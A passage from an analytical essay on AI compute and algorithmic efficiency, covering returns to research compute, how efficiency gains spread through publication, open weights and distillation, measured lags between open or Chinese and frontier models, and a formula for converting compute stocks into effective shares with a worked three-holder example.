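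In the middle column, even unlimited labour would raise progress only 2.2-fold, so a developer short of chips can't make up for the shortage by hiring. Buying more chips also does little for a developer that has plenty of them but too few researchers. Compute share predicts efficiency best when every developer is limited by compute.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

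| Innovation | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2016) | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures over many chips (2020) | negligible | 50,000 |
| Flash Attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

The Transformer's inventors ran their experiments on single machines with eight chips. One H100 at its rated speed could repeat all the operations in half a day. ZeRO needed almost no operations because it rearranges the same mathematics and a short test is enough to check it, but that test required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations.

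Barnett then found that a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of these projects, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. By the same reasoning, American export controls will probably do little to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries.

However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold across the dataset. Both grew faster than chips became cheaper, so researchers must have been spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Few universities could afford that, but it is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.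 Any of the five developers in Epoch AI's table of chip users could run hundreds of such projects at once.

These figures underestimate the compute that discovery takes. Papers mostly report the experiments that worked, and Barnett does not count failed attempts, earlier research or later tests at larger scale. Those later tests matter because some efficiency gains appear only in large training runs. The sample also leaves out post-training and anything that closed laboratories kept to themselves. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Barnett's evidence shows that a small holder can invent an important method, but it is much less informative about how many such methods a large holder can find, or how much better a large holder can tell which ones will work at frontier scale.

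### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker give compute a much larger role in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They write progress in methods as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency multiplier and E is compute for experiments. The exponent λ sets the return to extra experiments, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as methods get better. If experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency settles into a growth rate of

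growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

A developer must therefore keep enlarging its experiments to improve efficiency at the same percentage rate. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of efficiency. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that efficiency has improved about 3.5-fold a year. Halving that rate on a logarithmic scale would reduce the annual gain to about 1.9-fold.

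They apply the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The dates come from extending a 2019 to 2025 trend and may well be too late, but the delays show how much a slowdown matters if compute is the bottleneck.

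Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that owning compute also produces better methods. Their experiment tests a different part of their model, how training compute affects the length of tasks that language models can complete. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, that relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. But the language models in each family share a method, so the result can't show whether more experiments produce better methods.

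The paper also sketches a version that includes labour. Suppose labour and experimental compute have been growing at the same rate, with Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If compute growth then halves while labour growth continues unchanged, efficiency growth falls by only 22%, and the annual gain drops from 3.5-fold to 2.6-fold.

OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate as its models' task length, which doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. That is close to the 3.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency, so λ/β is about 1 in the compute-only version. If two developers share nothing, the one with ten times the experimental compute would then eventually have methods about ten times as efficient. If it also had ten times the training compute, it would have about a hundred times the effective compute. The smaller developer would then have about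 1% of their combined effective compute, compared with 9% of their combined training compute.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues shows no such pattern. Returns to experiments may be weaker than the model implies, because some of the progress it attributes to compute may come from researchers. Developers also build on each other's work. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and that share is probably too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

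### What sped up research at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which examined these inputs. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

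Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Including the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

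Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Capability grows through both training compute and better methods, so if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, and assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally. AI would then have to multiply labour by the square of that, or roughly 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about 12.

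METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly measured the answer to a much narrower question, how much a newer model speeds up one programming task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If all research labour sped up by that much and R&D compute did not change, Greenblatt's formula would give 38% faster progress. However, one well-defined programming task is weak evidence that all research labour would speed up that much.

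Tadepalli argues that R&D compute did not stay the same. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute. Progress then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI gets 55% of the credit and R&D compute gets 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for R&D compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute the argument, because compute for experiments can grow at a different rate.

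AI's share of the credit depends on how strongly Anthropic responded. Extra chips for experiments have to come from new purchases or other uses, such as serving customers. If R&D compute grew only in proportion to K^0.3, AI would get 80% of the credit for the two inputs' combined effect.

Tadepalli's argument requires R&D compute to have grown faster than before, and public spending figures can't show whether it did. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualised $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could evidently afford many more experiments, but the total doesn't show how much went to R&D, and steady growth would only have sustained the old pace of progress. Regular disclosures of compute allocation, which Anthropic proposes in *Measurements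 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, could eventually show whether growth in R&D compute sped up.

Part of the disagreement may be about what to credit to AI, since one could include the extra experiments that it made worthwhile. For compute share, it matters more whether a developer with the same AI but fewer chips could have sped up as much. Under Greenblatt's formula, it could not. If AI triples researchers' productivity, progress triples for a developer that also triples its R&D compute, but rises only 1.8-fold for one that can't.

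### R&D compute as a predictor of efficiency

R&D compute is probably a better predictor of future efficiency than total chips, because chips that serve customers don't test new methods. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI 46% more compute than Anthropic. But if Anthropic used two thirds of its compute for R&D and OpenAI used half, OpenAI's lead in R&D compute was only about 10%. Under Greenblatt's formula, with equal labour, a 46% lead gives 19% faster progress and a 10% lead gives 4% faster progress. Differences in talent or luck could easily mask a difference that small.

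Progress in methods would depend more on compute if AI systems did the research, because the labour would also run on chips. With human researchers, ten times as much R&D compute makes progress 2.8 times as fast. If AI did all the research, a developer with ten times the chips could run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments, so its progress would be up to ten times as fast. The gain could be smaller because, as Cotra points out about human teams, ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one, and the same may be true of AI agents. A developer with fewer chips but a better model could also get more research out of each chip.

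Some experts expect AI systems to find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, in a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into a single year. Others think a shortage of compute or of easy ideas would stop the loop. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that such a loop could leave economic and military power much more concentrated in a few companies or countries. If the loop does take hold, a small early lead in AI research might matter more than a large lead in chips. If compute is the bottleneck, R&D compute will remain a reasonable guide to how fast each developer's own methods improve, though rivals may still copy those methods.

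## How fast efficiency gains spread to other developers

Premise 3 allows holders to differ in efficiency for a while, provided the less efficient ones catch up quickly. If they do, an advantage in R&D compute will have little lasting effect on effective shares, because every holder will soon have each new method.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that developers can get better performance from the same budget each year, so every developer's best model improves, including the leader's.

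The paper's example has three actors: a large investor that develops frontier models, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and a compute-limited actor such as an academic group. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the secondary actor, and finally the compute-limited actor.

The paper gives no figures for this example, so those in the table are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that X would take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, that each actor's training compute stays constant, and that everyone's efficiency improves sixfold a year.

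| Actor | Compute for one run (FLOP) | Time until it reaches X | Large investor's effective compute by then (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor | 10²⁶ | 1 year | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Secondary actor | 10²⁵ | 2.3 years | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Compute-limited actor | 10²³ | 4.9 years | 6 × 10²⁹ |

All three developers have capability X within four years of its first appearance. But the large investor still has 10 times the effective compute of the secondary actor and 1,000 times that of the academic group, the same ratios as at the start. The spread of one capability is therefore weak evidence that AI capability as a whole is becoming less concentrated.

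Pilz and colleagues make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further progress and other developers catch up. In direct contests such as trading or litigation, by contrast, even a small lead can bring a large reward.

The ratios stay constant only because the example gives all actors equal access to improvements. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption because frontier developers have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If the large investor got each improvement a year before the secondary actor, its tenfold advantage in effective compute would become 60-fold.

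### Catching up with a capability that already exists

The catch-up rate is how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. It differs from progress at the frontier, which is how much advances in methods improve the best models for a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It is also easier to measure, because measuring progress at the frontier requires estimating how older methods would have performed at a scale that nobody tried.

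MIRI's December 2025 estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year is a catch-up rate. MIRI combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of 10 benchmarks. It tracked the least compute needed to reach each score, at five-point intervals on the index, and fitted a line on a logarithmic scale to the models that set new lows.

The median slope was 16-fold a year. A weighted mean, with weights the author chose by judgement, was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. The slopes of individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest line began with Grok 3 and covered less than seven months.

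Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that inefficient starting models, especially Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, inflated the result. He argued that their developers had used extra compute to make up for weak methods, so later models could match them with much less. In his view, catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini would be harder.

A rerun without those two models lowered the weighted mean to 44-fold and left the median at 16. Shah accepted that the models were not the main cause but still thought the estimate was too high. Later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

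Shah and MIRI ended up fairly close. Shah agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in a year. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. At 20-fold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model after nine months, compared with 15 months at sixfold, though the leader would normally have a better model by then.

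### Publication, rediscovery and open weights

Epoch AI points out that big laboratories still read the academic literature and can copy from open models, so publication doesn't particularly favour developers trying to catch up. Staff take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they move both to and from the leading developers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjustment for purchasing power, which helps the leaders attract talent.

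Developers can also rediscover a method once they know that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But a follower must still work out which details matter, and then complete a training run that might take three months, while the leader makes further progress. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to pay for research despite copying.

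Efficiency gains spread even faster through open weights, because anyone can download the finished model. Cursor, for example, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it didn't have to pay for the original pretraining. Open models have also become more useful. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

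Efficiency gains spread this way only while some well-funded developer chooses to give its models away. Meta argued for open models in 2024, but its Muse Spark model of April 2026 is available only through an online service.

### Distillation

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. DistilBERT, from 2019, was 40% smaller than BERT, the model it was trained to imitate, but kept 97% of BERT's language understanding. Followers now use a looser version, in which they train on answers collected from a rival's model. They need access to the rival's product to do this, but not to the model's parameters.

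The compute saved by distillation depends heavily on the skill. Epoch AI examined Qwen2.5 models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Matching their scores without distillation would have taken several times more pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and orders of magnitude more on MATH. The table compares three of these models with their teacher. AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and active parameters are those a model uses on each token.

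| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores nearly as high as its teacher on MATH but more than 20 points lower on each of the other tests. The MATH score alone would therefore greatly overstate how closely the model matches its teacher.

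Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of tasks several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough for R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But the leader can limit access to its strongest models, and a follower probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

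Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found evidence of increasingly sophisticated methods for training on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). But Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that distillation contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3's performance.

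Recent restrictions provide a partial test. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late because OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation and Washington has restricted access to overseas data centres. Because both happened together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the delay.

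### How many months followers are behind

Most of the available measurements come from Epoch AI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open models trail closed ones. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model.

| Comparison | Period or date | Lag | Source |
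|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | May 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
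| GLM-5.2 and the closest American model | July 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Models that run on one gaming chip and the frontier | August 2025 | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure relies on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. To allow for uncertain scores, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. The lag rises to six months if the open model's central score must be higher than the closed model's. The average capability gap was 8 ECI points, which the frontier takes about seven months to gain at its recent pace of 14 points a year. This also supports the longer estimate.

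The estimated lag also depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, rather than eight. CAISI found that the model scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but 44% to 78% on a private programming test. Developers may tune their models to public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

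Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag vary similarly. CAISI considers it comparable to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index to match it to GPT-5.4 and estimates a lag of 3.4 months.

Interconnects reported that Kimi K3 (July 2026) ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. The model did much worse in cybersecurity tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

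All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, so the true lag may be longer.

In August 2025, one gaming chip that cost less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, but its owner could not have trained any of them. This estimate is more than a year old. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmark scores overstate small models' abilities, so the lag on real work may have been somewhat longer even in August 2025.

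### The spread of reasoning training

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, ahead of many American companies, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The basic technique reached two other developers within about five months, and one of them used far less compute.

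Anthropic took longer to exploit the technique fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECI of about 142, close to the 143 that o1 had reached ten weeks earlier. OpenAI's o3 then scored 147 in April 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic did not match that until Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, more than five months later. The intervals around these scores are several points wide, so the lags are approximate.

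This fits nostalgebraist's reading of the ECI, in which OpenAI's trend steepened in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. If that is right, large-scale reasoning training took about a year to spread from one of the world's best-funded laboratories to another. At Epoch AI's rates of 14 points a year with reasoning and 6 without, a developer that adopted reasoning training a year late would fall 8 points behind, roughly what it would gain from eight times more compute without changing its method.

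### Copying a model and training the next one

A developer that can copy last year's best model may still be unable to build next year's. Epoch AI considers three routes for a follower: original research, imitating a rival's methods, and training on a rival's outputs. Only original research lets it overtake the leader. The other two mainly help it catch up, though catching up puts it in a better position to try something new.

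In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish between China's homegrown capability, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and capability derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models for research. They ask what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. A follower that depends mainly on distillation would soon run out of better models to learn from, while one with its own research could keep improving and take the lead.

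The present lag of six to eight months can't distinguish these cases, because it compares finished models. A country could stay seven months behind for years by copying and still be unable to advance the frontier.

Moonshot seems to be skilled at training models but dependent on foreign compute. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to good work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. But Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast is not neutral, since Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the restrictions, but it implies that good methods and access to rivals' models don't make up for missing chips.

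Compute share is a better measure of who can train new models than of who can use existing ones. A company with no training chips can download Kimi K3 and have most of its capabilities the same day.

### How long a lag compute share can tolerate

It would be tempting to take the measured lag of about seven months and conclude that the followers' methods are seven months old. But a model can be behind because its developer has worse methods, less compute or both. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year and the leader's training compute grows fivefold. The leader's effective compute then grows 30-fold a year, so a model seven months behind has

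30^(7/12) ≈ 7.3

times less effective compute than the latest one. If the follower also has a tenth of the leader's training compute, it must be getting about 1.4 times as much from each operation as the leader. Its methods would be slightly ahead, or distillation would be making up the difference.

Epoch AI's data contain a possible example of efficiency gains spreading. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with about 11 times as much compute, though that compute figure is speculative. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, progress over that interval explains a factor of only about 2.3. The rest of the difference could come from Kimi's slightly lower score, better methods, distillation or errors in the estimates.

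Suppose one holder's methods are L years older than another's, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The holder with the newer methods gets g^L times as much effective compute from each operation. If g is 6, a six-month lag gives a factor of about 2.4. The table shows how the length of the lag changes the smaller holder's share of effective compute.

| Lag in methods | Smaller holder has 40% of compute and lags | Smaller holder has 40%, larger lags | Smaller holder has 10% and lags | Smaller holder has 10%, larger lags |
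|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 month | 36% | 44% | 9% | 11% |
| 3 months | 30% | 51% | 7% | 15% |
| 6 months | 21% | 62% | 4% | 21% |
| 12 months | 10% | 80% | 2% | 40% |

If efficiency gains take one month to reach other developers, a holder's share of raw compute stays within about four percentage points of its share of effective compute. With a three-month lag, ranking two similar holders by raw compute can put them in the wrong order. With a six-month lag, raw compute share can be off by a factor of two even when the ranking is correct.

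The order of two holders reverses when the larger one's methods are older by more than

ln R / ln g years

where R is the ratio of their compute. For a 60–40 split, that is 2.7 months. Between the most and least compute-rich of the five leading developers, whose compute differed by a factor of 2.8 at the end of 2025, it is about seven months. For a tenfold difference it is 15 months, longer than any average lag in the table of measurements. Raw compute share is therefore a safe guide to who is ahead when the gap is around tenfold, but not among the leading laboratories, where a few months can decide the order.

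A follower that adopts every method six months late stays behind by a factor of 2.4 for as long as the leader keeps finding new methods.

Sudden advances distort compute shares more than the average rate of efficiency gains suggests. If efficiency improves at a steady sixfold a year, a developer four months behind is 1.8 times less efficient. But on some benchmarks, the first reasoning models performed as well as ordinary models that used about 10 times as much pretraining compute. For those tasks, a rival that took four months to copy the technique was up to 10 times less efficient until then.

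## Converting compute stocks into effective shares

Forecasters have been converting compute into effective compute for years, mostly to predict when AI will reach some level of capability. That requires only the leader's efficiency multiplier, whereas comparing holders of compute requires a multiplier for each one.

### What the forecasts multiply

Davidson's model of how fast AI might take off, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the simplest formula, in which effective compute equals software times physical compute. In its example, one operation with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software.

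Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized this kind of arithmetic in 2024 with the essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, counts progress in factors of ten. GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and better algorithms added another factor of 10 to 100, so effective compute grew between 30,000-fold and a million-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner expected compute and algorithms each to keep multiplying effective compute by about 3.2 a year, or half an order of magnitude. The essay counts chain-of-thought reasoning and tool use separately from effective compute, so this measure would miss much of the later improvement in reasoning models.

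A year later, the forecaster Eli Lifland used higher rates in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, with 4.5-fold a year from compute and 6.3-fold from software, or about 28-fold combined. The evidence for the software figure varied by field, from roughly threefold a year on general knowledge tests to more than tenfold in mathematics and coding.

These rates describe the frontier as a whole. Applied to every holder, they cancel out of the shares.

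The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also multiplies software efficiency by training compute in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model covers one leading company and assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, so it cannot represent a developer whose main advantage is private data. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker likewise focus on one company, converting OpenAI's projected compute into the length of tasks its models can complete.

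By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had become warier of effective compute. It now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default, partly because effective compute can't be defined without some measure of capability, and partly because treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Its model still links the two measures, with each tenfold increase in effective compute adding the same number of ECI points.

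That link also allows a rough conversion from a capability gap to a compute gap. The group estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind and that the frontier advances 15 points a year, which implies a gap of about nine points. Ho and colleagues' slope also gives about nine points for ten times the compute, so the best Chinese models would have roughly a tenth of the effective compute of the best American ones. This is a gap between training runs, so it can't be compared with the group's estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI compute, which is a stock of chips.

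### From world stock to one training run in *AI 2027*

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, goes all the way from the world's chips to individual training runs. For a run between July 2025 and February 2026, Dean multiplies a world stock of 18 million H100e by the leading company's 9% share and by the 40% of its compute that goes to training:

18,000,000 × 0.09 × 0.40 = 648,000 H100e

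At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilisation, eight months of training come to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure in the forecast.

The chip estimates have proved fairly accurate. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was using about 9% of them. The forecast training run looks much too large, at eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. The most likely cause is the 40% figure. Dean calls that part of the forecast a best guess and estimates that OpenAI used only 4% of its 2024 compute for research experiments, whereas Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's R&D compute that year.

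Dean also forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will have 20% of the world's AI compute and a unified Chinese project will have 12%. Neither figure includes an efficiency multiplier, so the American lead of 1.7 to 1 is in hardware only.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends this choice by arguing that algorithmic secrets leak, because companies poach each other's researchers, read each other's papers and learn from each other's products. It says the United States is probably ahead if there is any gap, and it forecasts that China's leading project will have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American project.

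The same article estimates that leading American and Chinese developers can be up to about a year apart. If the Chinese project's methods were six months old and efficiency improved sixfold a year, an American lead of 1.5 to 2 times in compute would become a lead of 3.7 to 4.9 times in effective compute. The fact that secrets leak therefore justifies using raw compute shares only if the leaks happen within weeks.

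The group makes the same assumption about secret projects. Its *Plan A* scenario describes an international deal to slow AI down, and estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a defender of the plan argues that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. If so, a covert project's raw share of compute is a fair guide to how far behind it would be, but a poor guide to what it could do. The median estimate of the diverted compute is 1.5 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and the project would have better methods than OpenAI had then.

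Raw shares are the right measure for some purposes. Europe 2031, which builds on Dean's forecast, projects each region's share of AI compute partly because foreign governments may hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts a lot of it. That leverage comes from the physical data centres and doesn't depend on who has the best methods.

### The formula for effective share

A holder's effective share is its installed compute, times the fraction it can use for training, times its relative efficiency, divided by the total of that product for all holders:

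sᵢ = KᵢVᵢgᵢ / (K₁V₁g₁ + K₂V₂g₂ + …)

K is installed compute. V is the usable fraction, which combines the share of chips in operation, the share of operating chips used for training, and utilisation. g is the gain from each holder's methods relative to a common reference method.

If gains depend on scale, g has to change with the size of the holder's training runs. A simple way to add this is

gᵢ(Cᵢ) = gᵢ × (Cᵢ / C₀)^γ

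where Cᵢ is the compute in the holder's largest run, C₀ is the run size at which the analyst measured the gains, and γ sets how strongly they grow. With γ at zero, the second factor disappears. Cᵢ must be the size of a run, not of the stock. The value of γ also belongs to a particular reference method, so an exponent measured against LSTMs can't be combined with gains measured against a modern Transformer.

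### An example with three holders

Suppose three hypothetical holders own all the world's AI chips. The large one rents out many of its chips. The medium one focuses on training and has newer methods, while the small one follows the others and has older methods. The differences between the holders vary in size across the low, middle and high assumptions.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
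| Installed compute | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Usable fraction (low, middle, high) | 10%, 10%, 10% | 12%, 15%, 20% | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Relative efficiency (low, middle, high) | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.5, 3 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 |

These ranges are not extreme. An efficiency of 3 is close to the widest gap between the central estimates for the five leading developers, and a six-month lag would reduce efficiency to about 0.4 if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

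Under the middle assumptions, the products are:

- Large: 60 × 0.10 × 1 = 6
- Medium: 30 × 0.15 × 1.5 = 6.75
- Small: 10 × 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.6

The total is 13.35, so the medium holder has 6.75 / 13.35, or 50.6%. The table gives all the shares, with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for each case.

| | Large | Medium | Small | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shares | 60% | 30% | 10% | 4,600 |
| Low | 54.0% | 38.8% | 7.2% | 4,472 |
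| Middle | 44.9% | 50.6% | 4.5% | 4,597 |
| High | 24.6% | 73.8% | 1.6% | 6,049 |

The medium holder has half as many chips as the large one, so it takes the lead when its advantages in usable fraction and efficiency multiply to more than 2. Their product is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 under the low assumptions and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 under the middle ones. The concentration index is almost the same for the raw shares as for the effective shares under the middle assumptions, even though the leader changes from the large holder to the medium one.

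Changing one input at a time from the middle case shows which input matters most. The range for installed compute is plus or minus 25%, about as wide as Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI.

| Input changed | Range | Medium holder's share |
|---|---|---|
| Medium holder's efficiency | 1.2 to 3 | 45.0% to 67.2% |
| Medium holder's usable fraction | 12% to 20% | 45.0% to 57.7% |
| Medium holder's installed compute | 22.5 to 37.5 | 43.4% to 56.1% |
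| Scale exponent γ | 0 to 0.39 | 50.6% to 48.9% |
| Small holder's efficiency | 0.4 to 0.8 | 51.3% to 49.8% |

Efficiency affects the result most, but only because it has the widest range. Doubling the stock, the usable fraction or the efficiency has the same effect in the formula. Outsiders also know the least about efficiency. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's compute spans less than a factor of two, while the regression by Mertens and colleagues left OpenAI's efficiency uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand.

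The medium holder leads in the middle case, but the large holder leads if the medium holder's efficiency, usable fraction or installed compute is at the bottom of its range.

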